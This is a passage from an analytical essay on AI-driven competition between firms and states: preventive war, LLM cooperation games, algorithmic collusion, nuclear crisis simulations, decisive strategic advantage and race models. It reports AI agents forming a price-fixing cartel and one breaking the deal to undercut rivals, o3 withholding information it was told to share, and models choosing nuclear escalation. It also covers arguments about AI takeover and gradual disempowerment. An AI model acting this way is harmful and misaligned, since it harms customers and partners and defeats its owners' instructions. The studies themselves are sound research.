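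### Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI?

If A's growing strength comes from AGI, the worked example describes a preventive war over AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios for a preventive attack. It considers how large the expected shift in power would be, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders thought conflict with the rival was coming anyway.

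The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that war is unlikely, but that an attack is relatively more likely when a state has AGI and wants to keep its monopoly than when a state wants to stop a rival from getting AGI first. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know what it stood to lose and might have better weapons to defend it.

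Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, infers from the study that teaching leaders to take AGI seriously could make war more likely, because they are most likely to attack if they believe that AGI will bring sudden and lasting military dominance. RAND exercises give this some support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage recommended a more aggressive response. But the participants were role-playing, and no real government has faced the choice.

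Fearon argues that AGI would not shift power enough to justify an attack on a nuclear state. North Korea is far poorer and weaker than the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. To remove that protection, AGI would have to find and destroy nearly every warhead at once, including those on submarines and mobile launchers, using a plan that nobody could test in advance. Near-perfect missile defence would not be enough, because an enemy could smuggle bombs in.

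Nuclear weapons also increase the losses an attacker can expect. If each side lost 5 from fighting in the worked example, whoever won, that loss would cancel the expected gain from B's even chance of winning 10, and B would do better to take this period's income and wait.

Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, replies that stability depends on what leaders believe. A leader who wrongly thought that a rival's AI was about to disarm his country could attack anyway. Better information would calm a leader with this fear if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, but if Fearon is wrong, it would confirm the fear and show the leader how long he had to act.

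A state that wanted to attack a rival's AI projects would also face practical obstacles. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to start a war over, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

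They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This is weak protection, because they also quote Donald Trump saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" China may be different for now. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a larger share of influential people there doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, although Chinese intelligence could probably follow American projects closely. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans build superintelligence first and then copy it, in which case bombing American laboratories would destroy what China hoped to steal.

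Covert attacks are a more realistic worry than open war. The bargaining range is as wide as the losses both sides would suffer by fighting, so a cyberattack that takes few resources and can't be traced leaves very little room for a bargain. Mueller points out that an attack with almost no downside may be worth trying even if it will probably fail. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed and hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that an attack would achieve less. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should put resilience ahead of winning the race.

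Hardened data centres do not reassure a rival that fears what the machines inside them will produce. Mueller's other suggestions include sharing technology, so that rivals have less to gain from an attack. In Fearon's model, this would work best if the technology were shared before the shift in power, because the stronger state could break a promise to share it afterwards.

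## Do AI systems compete less than people when they act for others?

Several airlines have begun to use generative AI to set fares, and defence ministries are exploring the use of AI for advice in a crisis. An agent is an AI system that acts on somebody's behalf instead of only answering questions. If agents were more cooperative than the people they replaced, firms and states might compete less even though they still had the same reasons to compete.

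An agent's behaviour depends on both the goal its owner gives it and its disposition, which is what it tends to do when its instructions leave the choice open. If the owner wants to drive a competitor out of business, a perfectly obedient agent will work towards that, perhaps more effectively than the owner's staff would. A cooperative disposition can reduce competition only if the owner's instructions leave the agent some choice about how to treat competitors.

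### Games in which defecting pays

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) came close to testing dispositions alone, because it gave models the rules of a game but no goal. In its public goods game, four players start with 100 points each, and each chooses whether to keep them or put them into a common fund. The fund doubles and the players share it equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back from that contribution, so each player does better by keeping them. But each player ends up with 200 points if all four contribute, and 100 if nobody does.

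OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Its o1 model, which reasons at length before answering, contributed in 20. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through 15 steps of reasoning first, its contribution rate fell to 33%, which suggests that reasoning lowers the rate and that the gap isn't just due to other differences between the two models.

They also had groups of four play for ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1's reasoning led it to keep its points while GPT-4o contributed, so o1 earned more. But the same reasoning led groups made up entirely of o1 to earn only 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups.

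The models were told that they were taking part in a study, and their training data may well include writing about this game, so they could have treated it as a textbook exercise. If so, their answers are a poor guide to how they would behave toward a real business partner.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 newer models on 38 games. One game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same as in the example of two AI companies deciding whether to release a model. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play a prisoner's dilemma once.

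The two models' figures are not strictly comparable because the largest models played only against simple programs with fixed strategies, while the smaller ones also played each other. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and under 5% of the time after its opponent defected, so its overall cooperation rate depended heavily on which opponents it played. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) also found that models built to reason base their choices more on the partner's strategy than other models do.

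In the last round, when nobody could retaliate afterwards, Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. It behaved like a player that cooperates only while it benefits, and a firm dealing with such an agent should be careful as a contract nears its end.

Recent models seem much less generous in games that they play only once, although most real rivals meet again. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four such dilemmas, and all six defected throughout, whether they were large or small and whether or not they reasoned first.

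### Sharing a lake

Restraint can also benefit a selfish player if the game lasts long enough. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit, so the agents can take 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If they leave less than 5 tons, the stock collapses. They choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and can then talk.

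Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on this game and two similar ones, about a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource from collapsing for all 12 months in just over half its runs. Most of the models never managed it. The researchers thought the weaker models failed because they could not work out how their catches would affect the group later. Letting the models talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%.

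Newer models have done better at the basic game. In one version from *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and groups of GPT-5.4 Mini each lasted all 12 rounds in all five runs. In two other versions, every run with GPT-5.4 Mini ended with no survivors.

Unequal power makes it harder for AI agents to share a resource. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents drew on a pool of $120, and whatever they left doubled each round, up to the original amount. Agents with equal power kept the pool nearly full, but the more unequal their power, the sooner and more often it collapsed. Firms and states rarely have equal power, so experiments with identical agents may make cooperation look easier than it is.

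### Does cooperation rise with capability?

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether AI agents would cooperate when they had no reason not to. Ten copies of a model each held pieces of information that the others needed for their tasks. Agents lost nothing by sending a piece, and each was instructed to maximise the revenue of the whole group. Groups of OpenAI's o3 still completed only 17% as many tasks as a simple program that asked for everything it needed and sent everything it was asked for. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many.

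The researchers then tested whether o3 was incompetent or unhelpful. Its groups reached 95% when software answered every request automatically, but 15% when software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them. o3 could do the work, but it withheld or delayed information that its instructions called for it to share. An agent's disposition can therefore make it more competitive than its owner wants.

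The studies that allow a comparison between weaker or older models and stronger or newer ones disagree about the direction.

| Study | Models compared | Measure | Weaker or older | Stronger or newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado | GPT-4o and o1 | Trials in which the model contributed | 96% | 20% |
| Li and Shirado | Gemini 2.0 Flash without and with reasoning | Trials in which the model contributed | 100% | 2% |
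| Li and Shirado | Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with reasoning | Trials in which the model contributed | 99% | 93% |
| Piatti and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | Runs in which the resource lasted 12 months | 0% | 53% |
| Affonso | GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano | Cooperation rate | 50% | 1.5% |
| Affonso | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash | Cooperation rate | 8% | 57% |
| Yadav and colleagues | o3-mini and o3 | Share of achievable tasks completed | 50% | 17% |

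More capable AI systems don't consistently cooperate more or less than weaker ones, partly because the games reward different behavior. A selfish player that reasons better will see that it should keep its points in a one-off public goods game, but leave fish in the lake in a fishing game. If capable agents are mainly better at working out what benefits them, whether they cooperate more or less will depend on whether cooperation benefits them in that game.

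That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's and Google's small models moved in opposite directions on the same games. Affonso found that a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Training choices therefore probably matter a great deal, and a firm that upgrades its agent may get one that negotiates very differently. Yadav and colleagues also found almost no relation between capability and performance across their eight models (a correlation of 0.16), though a sample that small can't rule one out.

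Most of these games are also short. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round and 25% when it could see 80. Google's Gemma-3-12B stayed at 100% throughout. Companies remember years of dealings with their rivals, so a ten-round game may provide little evidence of how some agents would behave in business.

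### When cooperation harms customers

Cooperation between sellers can be bad for everyone else. In a cartel, for example, firms agree to keep prices high instead of competing for customers, so their customers pay more.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) studies a simulated market that shows this trade-off clearly. Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. If each firm sets the price that is best for it given the other's price, both charge $1.47, and the paper's demand formula implies that they sell about 94 units in total. A monopolist owning both firms would charge $1.92 and sell about 73 units, so some customers would pay more and others would not buy at all.

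| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.92 | $1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| $1.47 | $1.92 | 37 | 12 |
| $1.92 | $1.47 | 12 | 37 |
| $1.47 | $1.47 | 22 | 22 |

With only these two prices to choose from, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means overcharging customers. A firm earns 3 more by charging the low price when its rival charges the high one (greed), and 10 more when its rival also charges the low one (fear). o1's tendency to defect, which made it a bad partner in the public goods game, would benefit customers here by leading it to charge the low price.

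Fish and her co-authors gave each firm an agent based on GPT-4 and told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not suggest collusion, the agents could not message each other, and nobody told them that the competitor was also a machine. Over 300 rounds, the agents still settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, the average price was $1.79 and each firm earned about 27.

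The agents wrote notes to themselves between rounds, sometimes warning against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the experiment and added such a warning to an agent's notes. The agent then set higher prices. Fear of retaliation, which sustains human cartels, seems to have helped sustain these prices too.

Small changes to the instructions also affected prices, which were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the prompt mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms divided up markets between them, again without communicating. Such coordination is a problem for regulators who are used to looking for an agreement. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, warned companies in May 2026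 that "the model did it" does not count as compliance.

Agents that can talk to each other have made explicit deals. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, has agents run simulated vending-machine businesses for a year. The agents handle stock and prices and negotiate with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices in this version.

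In a later round, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed and could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed (Reece, 2026, citing a TechCrunch report). It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance to take its competitors' customers. Opus 5 still finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

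The benchmark ranks agents by how much money they end up with, so both the cartel and the betrayal served the goal of making money. A human manager might have had the same idea, but would also have had to consider the risk of prison.

### Agents in a nuclear crisis

Simulated crises so far give little support to Sarah Kreps's hope that advanced AI would help states read each other's signals. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that several early models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with American national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and the wording of the scenario affected them strongly.

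In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer crises with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action, then secretly chose their actual one from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The choices took effect simultaneously, so each side had to guess the other's move.

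At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from minor ones to complete surrender, but none chose any of them. When one side took a nuclear step, including threats, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. Its opponents had wrongly predicted, based on its earlier restraint, that it would stay restrained. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme move, but the game replaced it with all-out war under a rule that occasionally made a player's move more violent to imitate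 accidents.

Credible signals did not reliably prevent escalation. Two copies of Claude that treated each other's threats as credible used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. In a different scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 also treated each other as credible but went 40 turns without using nuclear weapons.

Payne's results are hard to compare with the behavior of human leaders. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which makes these models look far more dangerous, but Payne points out that the historical record contains few great-power crises, and no people played his game for comparison. His prompts also assigned the models roles, including a leader who liked taking risks, and some scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again. The models often cited these details to justify escalating. When a model told to play a reckless leader acts recklessly, it is following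 instructions, so its behavior is weak evidence of how it would act without that role. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other scenario details.

His results still suggest that testing a military adviser in calm conditions may not show whether it will stay calm in a crisis.

### Owners choose their agents

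Even if developers managed to build reliably cooperative agents, firms and states would still decide whether to use them. A government whose agent lost every crisis, as GPT-5.2 did when there was no deadline, would probably rewrite the agent's instructions or replace it.

Markets put similar pressure on owners. When Fish and her co-authors gave one firm the prompt that mentioned undercutting and its competitor the prompt that did not, the firm with the more aggressive prompt earned more. Each firm therefore has an incentive to make its agent a little more aggressive, even if both would earn more with gentler agents. In early tests of single firms, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused to keep setting prices in two runs out of three, once because its advice might "take advantage of consumers". The researchers instead used GPT-4, which also set better prices, and a company would probably make the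 same choice.

One owner who tells an AI to act selfishly can make cooperation among a group of AIs fail more often. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to established groups of GPT-4o agents sharing a resource, and told it to maximise its own profit without caring about the others. The share of runs in which the resource lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, though in some runs the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

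Changing the rules may produce more cooperation than relying on agents to be nice. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If the players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays its partner 2, defecting on a cooperator yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0. Whatever its partner does, a player then gets 1 less by defecting than by cooperating (greed and fear are both −1), so even a completely selfish agent does best by cooperating.

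Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts like this were among the most effective remedies. Mediators, third parties that choose moves for players who delegate their decisions, also worked well. A mediator can cooperate only when everyone has delegated. Repeated play helped much less when partners kept changing. The researchers then simulated a population in which the models that earned most became more common. Such selection favours defectors when there are no contracts or other remedies, but with these remedies it made cooperation more frequent.

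This is the most encouraging result for people who expect AI to reduce harmful competition, because it does not require owners to be generous. But someone has to enforce the contract, which the simulation did automatically. Companies can usually go to court to enforce a contract, unless it fixes prices, whereas no court can force one state to pay another.

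## Would a single winner end the contest, and what if nobody wins?

No court can force states to keep their agreements, but a state strong enough to defeat all the others could. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that whoever first builds AI far more capable than people might gain this much power, which he called a decisive strategic advantage, and use it to become a singleton, which no rival could challenge.

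A singleton could be a democratic world government as well as a dictatorship. Firms could still compete for customers and people for status, as they do inside a peaceful country today. But states could no longer fight each other, and AI developers could no longer escape safety rules by moving abroad.

A company or state could become the single winner through AI only if it got well ahead, its AI sped up its research enough to widen the lead, and its rivals were slow to copy it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the winner would have to keep control of its own AI, which is harder when development is fast.

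### Can a head start become dominance?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability. An AI at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so a leader may need to be many levels ahead to dominate its rivals. Such a lead is hard to gain if each level takes much more computing power and data than the last, because catching up is then easier than leading.

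Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, modelled how a lead might widen anyway. There are two blocs, a leader and a follower. The technology gap, x, measures how much better the leader's AI is, and the deployment gap, z, measures how much more the leader's economy uses it (both are logarithms of ratios). Imitation closes the technology gap at rate a, and the follower's own adoption of AI closes the deployment gap at rate b. But the leader learns from using its AI, which improves the technology at rate β, and better AI gets used more, at rate ρ. Once the initial head start has faded, and while hardware is plentiful, the gaps change as follows:

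dx/dt = βz − ax

dz/dt = ρx − bz

The gaps widen if βρ > ab. Suppose each gap would close at 20% a year if nothing else affected it, so that a and b are both 0.2 and ab is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09, and x and z eventually grow by about 10% a year. The leader can pull away even if its AI does no AI research. If its AI does speed up research, a can become negative, and the technology gap then widens even without the effect of deployment.

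Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, picking its parameters at random from wide ranges. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in about half the runs, and the two blocs converged in about a fifth. These shares depend on the ranges chosen, so they are not odds. The value of a was drawn evenly from between −0.5 and 0.3, so AI research fed on itself in about five runs out of eight. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps, which implies that nearly four in five of them ended with such a gap, compared with about one in twenty of the other runs.

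Dominance in the model therefore depends mostly on whether AI can speed up AI research enough for the leader to advance faster than rivals can copy it, which is the point in dispute. To get the most extreme value of a, Sytsma assumed that automation would make software progress four times as fast and guessed that a quarter of the resulting advantage would remain after copying. The model also leaves out the possibility that the leader loses control of its AI.

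A hundredfold income gap does not guarantee a decisive strategic advantage. The American economy is already hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, but the United States has not been able to disarm North Korea.

### How large are the leads now?

If a lead in AI made it easier to get further ahead, followers should be falling further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took each major open-weight model's score and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. Epoch AI makes similar estimates for general ability and, in *Open-weight models*, for skill at hacking. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports figures from the UK's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers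 cannot train on.

| Source | What it compares with the best closed models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
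| NDTV, on the UK institute | Chinese open-weight models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight models on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight models on private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The followers are months behind, and there is no clear sign that the gap is widening. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public in November 2026. But Raschka notes that companies may have reached these test scores earlier with models they kept private. The gap is also larger on private tests, which suggests that public tests understate how far behind the followers are.

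The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. Sytsma cites estimates that better software doubles what developers get out of the same chips about every six months, and that automated research could shorten this to one or two months. If a follower is three months behind, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient with a doubling every six months, and eight times as efficient with a doubling every month. A steady three-month gap would then be much less reassuring than it is now.

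Followers keep up partly by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much this helps. If China could not distil American models, the United States' advantage in computing power for training would give it a 13-month lead, but distillation closes about half of that gap. Followers also have good ideas of their own. Moonshot, a company with about 300 employees, came close to the leading American models with Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought that distillation alone could not explain the model's results.

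A rival government could also steal a model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reach level two or three, but keeping out the best-resourced states requires level five. If companies cannot fix this, any lead that consists only of better models is at risk.

Computing power is harder to copy or steal. In November 2026, Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate that Huawei's Horinger site, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Epoch AI does not expect the gap to close this decade, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

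One site's capacity is a poor guide to a whole country's, though. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, including chips it rents abroad, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower. That is about 35 times the capacity of Horinger and more than twice that of Colossus 2. China could have a model nearly as good as the best American one and still be unable to run as many copies of it. Similarly, nearly all of Sytsma's hundredfold gaps that arose without self-improving AI did so because the leader kept spending its extra income on hardware.

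### Four years with the only bomb

The United States once had something close to a decisive strategic advantage. From July 1945 to August 1949 it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its factories made roughly half the world's manufactured goods. Yet during those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States flew food and coal into the city and did not use nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union.

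The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe before bombing had much effect. The Harmon report, a 1949 American military study, concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves make the country surrender. Many Americans also found the idea of starting such a war abhorrent. A state can therefore have a monopoly on the most powerful weapon without being able, or willing, to dominate everybody else.

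The lead was also shorter than the Americans thought. The CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets first tested one almost four years earlier. Spies had supplied the design, and the device was nearly a copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations to put a single international authority in charge of nuclear technology by agreement. The authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work and inspect every country, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed that states ban and destroy the bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining,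 but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

Historians disagree about whether either government seriously wanted a deal. Even if both did, they faced a commitment problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop work on a bomb while the Americans still had theirs, and the Americans would have had to disarm before they could be sure nobody was cheating. The American lead made agreement harder because the two sides had different things to give up.

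AI might favour the leader more than the bomb did because, unlike a bomb, it can help to design better versions of itself and can improve factories, weapons and spying at the same time. But the American lead in 1945 was about four years, and the AI leads that Raschka and Epoch AI measure are a few months. To do better than the United States did, an AI leader would have to turn a much shorter lead into an advantage over rivals that already have nuclear weapons.

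### A bigger prize makes a fiercer race

The prospect of a singleton would intensify competition until somebody won. Rivals spend more when the prize is worth more, and permanent world dominance is about as valuable as a prize can be. Coming second would also be much worse than losing an ordinary contest, so fear would push rivals to compete harder too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that these incentives are weaker than they look because winning is worth less than it seems. They first model the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They lower the payoff when both race to 1, because racing makes accidents and nuclear war more likely. Then they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. They conclude that racing is no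 longer the dominant strategy.

With these numbers, though, racing is still at least as good as waiting. It does equally well against a rival that waits, and it gets 1 instead of 0 against a rival that races. Greed no longer gives a state a reason to race, but fear still does, so their case depends on making the rival less likely to race. They argue that a state can do this by not racing itself, because racing would convince the rival that it has to race too. They also recommend agreements that each side can check. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

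A leader may also never feel far enough ahead to slow down. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), asked people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need before it could do so. Nobody gave her a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

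Followers have a reason to attack early. Sytsma tested what they could do once the leader's income was five times theirs, in runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap. The strongest measures, which restricted the leader's access to chips and slowed its research, prevented that gap in 93% of the runs in which advances in AI did not speed up further AI research, but in only 12% of the runs in which they did. A government that expects self-improving AI would therefore want to sabotage a rival before it could be sure that the rival was pulling away, and some of the sabotage would probably hit projects that were never going to win.

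Victory might not end the fighting either, because people could still fight over who controls the winner. In AD 69 Rome had four emperors in turn, as armies of the same empire fought each other to put their own commanders on the throne. Bostrom's definition of a singleton excludes this only by requiring that it be able to suppress challenges from within, which a real government or company might fail to do. AI could make the problem worse, because a faction that controlled the machines would need few human supporters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count such a takeover among the catastrophic risks of AI, because an AI that does exactly what its controllers want is as useful to a small group of usurpers as to anyone else.

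### Losing ground while getting richer

If nobody wins, competition might slowly remove everyone who declines to compete. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made this argument famous in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He imagines a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. But each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so nobody makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, they all earn $700. If one owner then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699, so they have a reason to switch theirs off too, until the lake is as dirty as before.

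Alexander thought that wherever people can gain an advantage by giving up something they value, those who do so will do better, and the rest will have to copy them or lose out. He acknowledged that spare resources can protect people who refuse, but he expected that protection to be temporary.

Abundance would not fully answer him, because people can be rich and still lose influence by falling behind. Suppose two blocs start with equal wealth. One grows at 30% a year. The other grows at 25%, because it spends more of its income on safety, leisure and people who have lost their jobs. After 20 years the faster bloc is 190 times as rich as it was at the start and the slower one is 87 times as rich. Nobody in either bloc need be poor, but the faster bloc now has about 69% of their combined wealth. At the same rates it would have 90% after 56 years and 99% after 117. The slower bloc would lose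 little comfort, but it would lose much of what depends on relative wealth, such as military strength, influence over international rules and the ability to outbid others for land.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks applied similar reasoning to AI systems. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet these conditions because developers make many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy the ones that do best. If companies and armies get ahead by giving AI more freedom, the systems that spread will tend to be those good at gaining influence, whether or not anyone wanted that trait.

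*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) reaches a related conclusion without assuming that any AI seeks power. Governments look after citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need employees and customers. AI could do the work, generate the tax revenue and fight. A state that kept people in these roles for their own sake would then pay more for the same results and fall behind states that did not. Even if each replacement were voluntary and sensible, people could end up with little influence over the institutions that govern them.

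Alexander thought that only a superintelligence with human values, if it were powerful enough, could permanently stop destructive competition everywhere. Such a superintelligence would be a singleton, so anyone who accepts his argument has to weigh the slow losses from continued competition against the dangers of a race to rule the world.

### How slower actors might survive

A bloc with a shrinking share of the world's wealth can still survive if defending is easier than attacking. A military rule of thumb is that an attacker on land needs about three times the defender's strength. If both blocs in the growth example spent the same share of their wealth on arms, the faster-growing one would not have that advantage until year 28. If the slower one spent twice the share, it would be safe until about year 46, as long as the extra spending did not slow its growth further. Nuclear weapons could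 protect it for much longer.

However, AI might favour attackers in some areas. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Such attacks endanger everyone, but they could also let a weaker power threaten a stronger one.

Law can protect slower actors too. In the growth example, a levy of just under 4% a year on the faster bloc's wealth would bring its growth down to 25%. Countries already prevent some kinds of competition. For example, they ban child labour, so a decent employer does not lose business to one that hires children. Laws like these are harder to enforce across borders, but a large market can impose conditions on what it imports. The European Union's carbon border levy charges importers for the emissions from making goods such as steel and cement. Kulveit and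 his co-authors would reply that such laws depend on governments that still answer to people.

There may also be too little variation for selection to have much effect. If the two blocs grew at 30% and 29%, the faster would have only 54% of the total after 20 years. If they took turns growing faster, neither would gain. AI systems may vary less than living things because a few companies train most of the leading ones and then run huge numbers of identical copies. These companies can also choose which traits to keep, which makes the process more like breeding dogs than like evolution in the wild. Hendrycks replies that the companies are themselves under pressure to win.

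Copying reduces variation as well, since a slower bloc can adopt whatever makes its rival grow faster. If the rival has a better factory design, the slower bloc copies it and catches up without giving up anything it values. But if the rival grows faster because it spends less on safety, the slower bloc can keep its share of the world's wealth only by cutting its own safety spending.

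## What do models and experiments say about races to build AI?

A firm that cuts safety spending to keep up with a rival would also suffer if its AI caused a disaster. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of AI races to work out when this shared danger would slow the racers down.

### A race between two firms

Suppose two equally capable firms are racing to build AGI, and each can go carefully or fast. A careful firm that wins has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and a fast one has a 20% chance. A fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time, while two firms going at the same pace are equally likely to win. The winner gets a prize worth 100 unless there is a disaster, in which case both firms lose 100.

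If both firms are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning and a 95% chance of enjoying the prize if it wins, which is worth 47.5. Each also has a 5% chance of losing 100, so it can expect 42.5 overall. If only one firm goes fast, the chance of a disaster is 17% (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5%). The fast firm can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 − 17 = 47, and the careful one 0.2 × 0.95 × 100 − 17 = 2. If both go fast, each can expect 20. Going fast is better whatever the rival does, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma and both go fast.

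A worse disaster changes the game.

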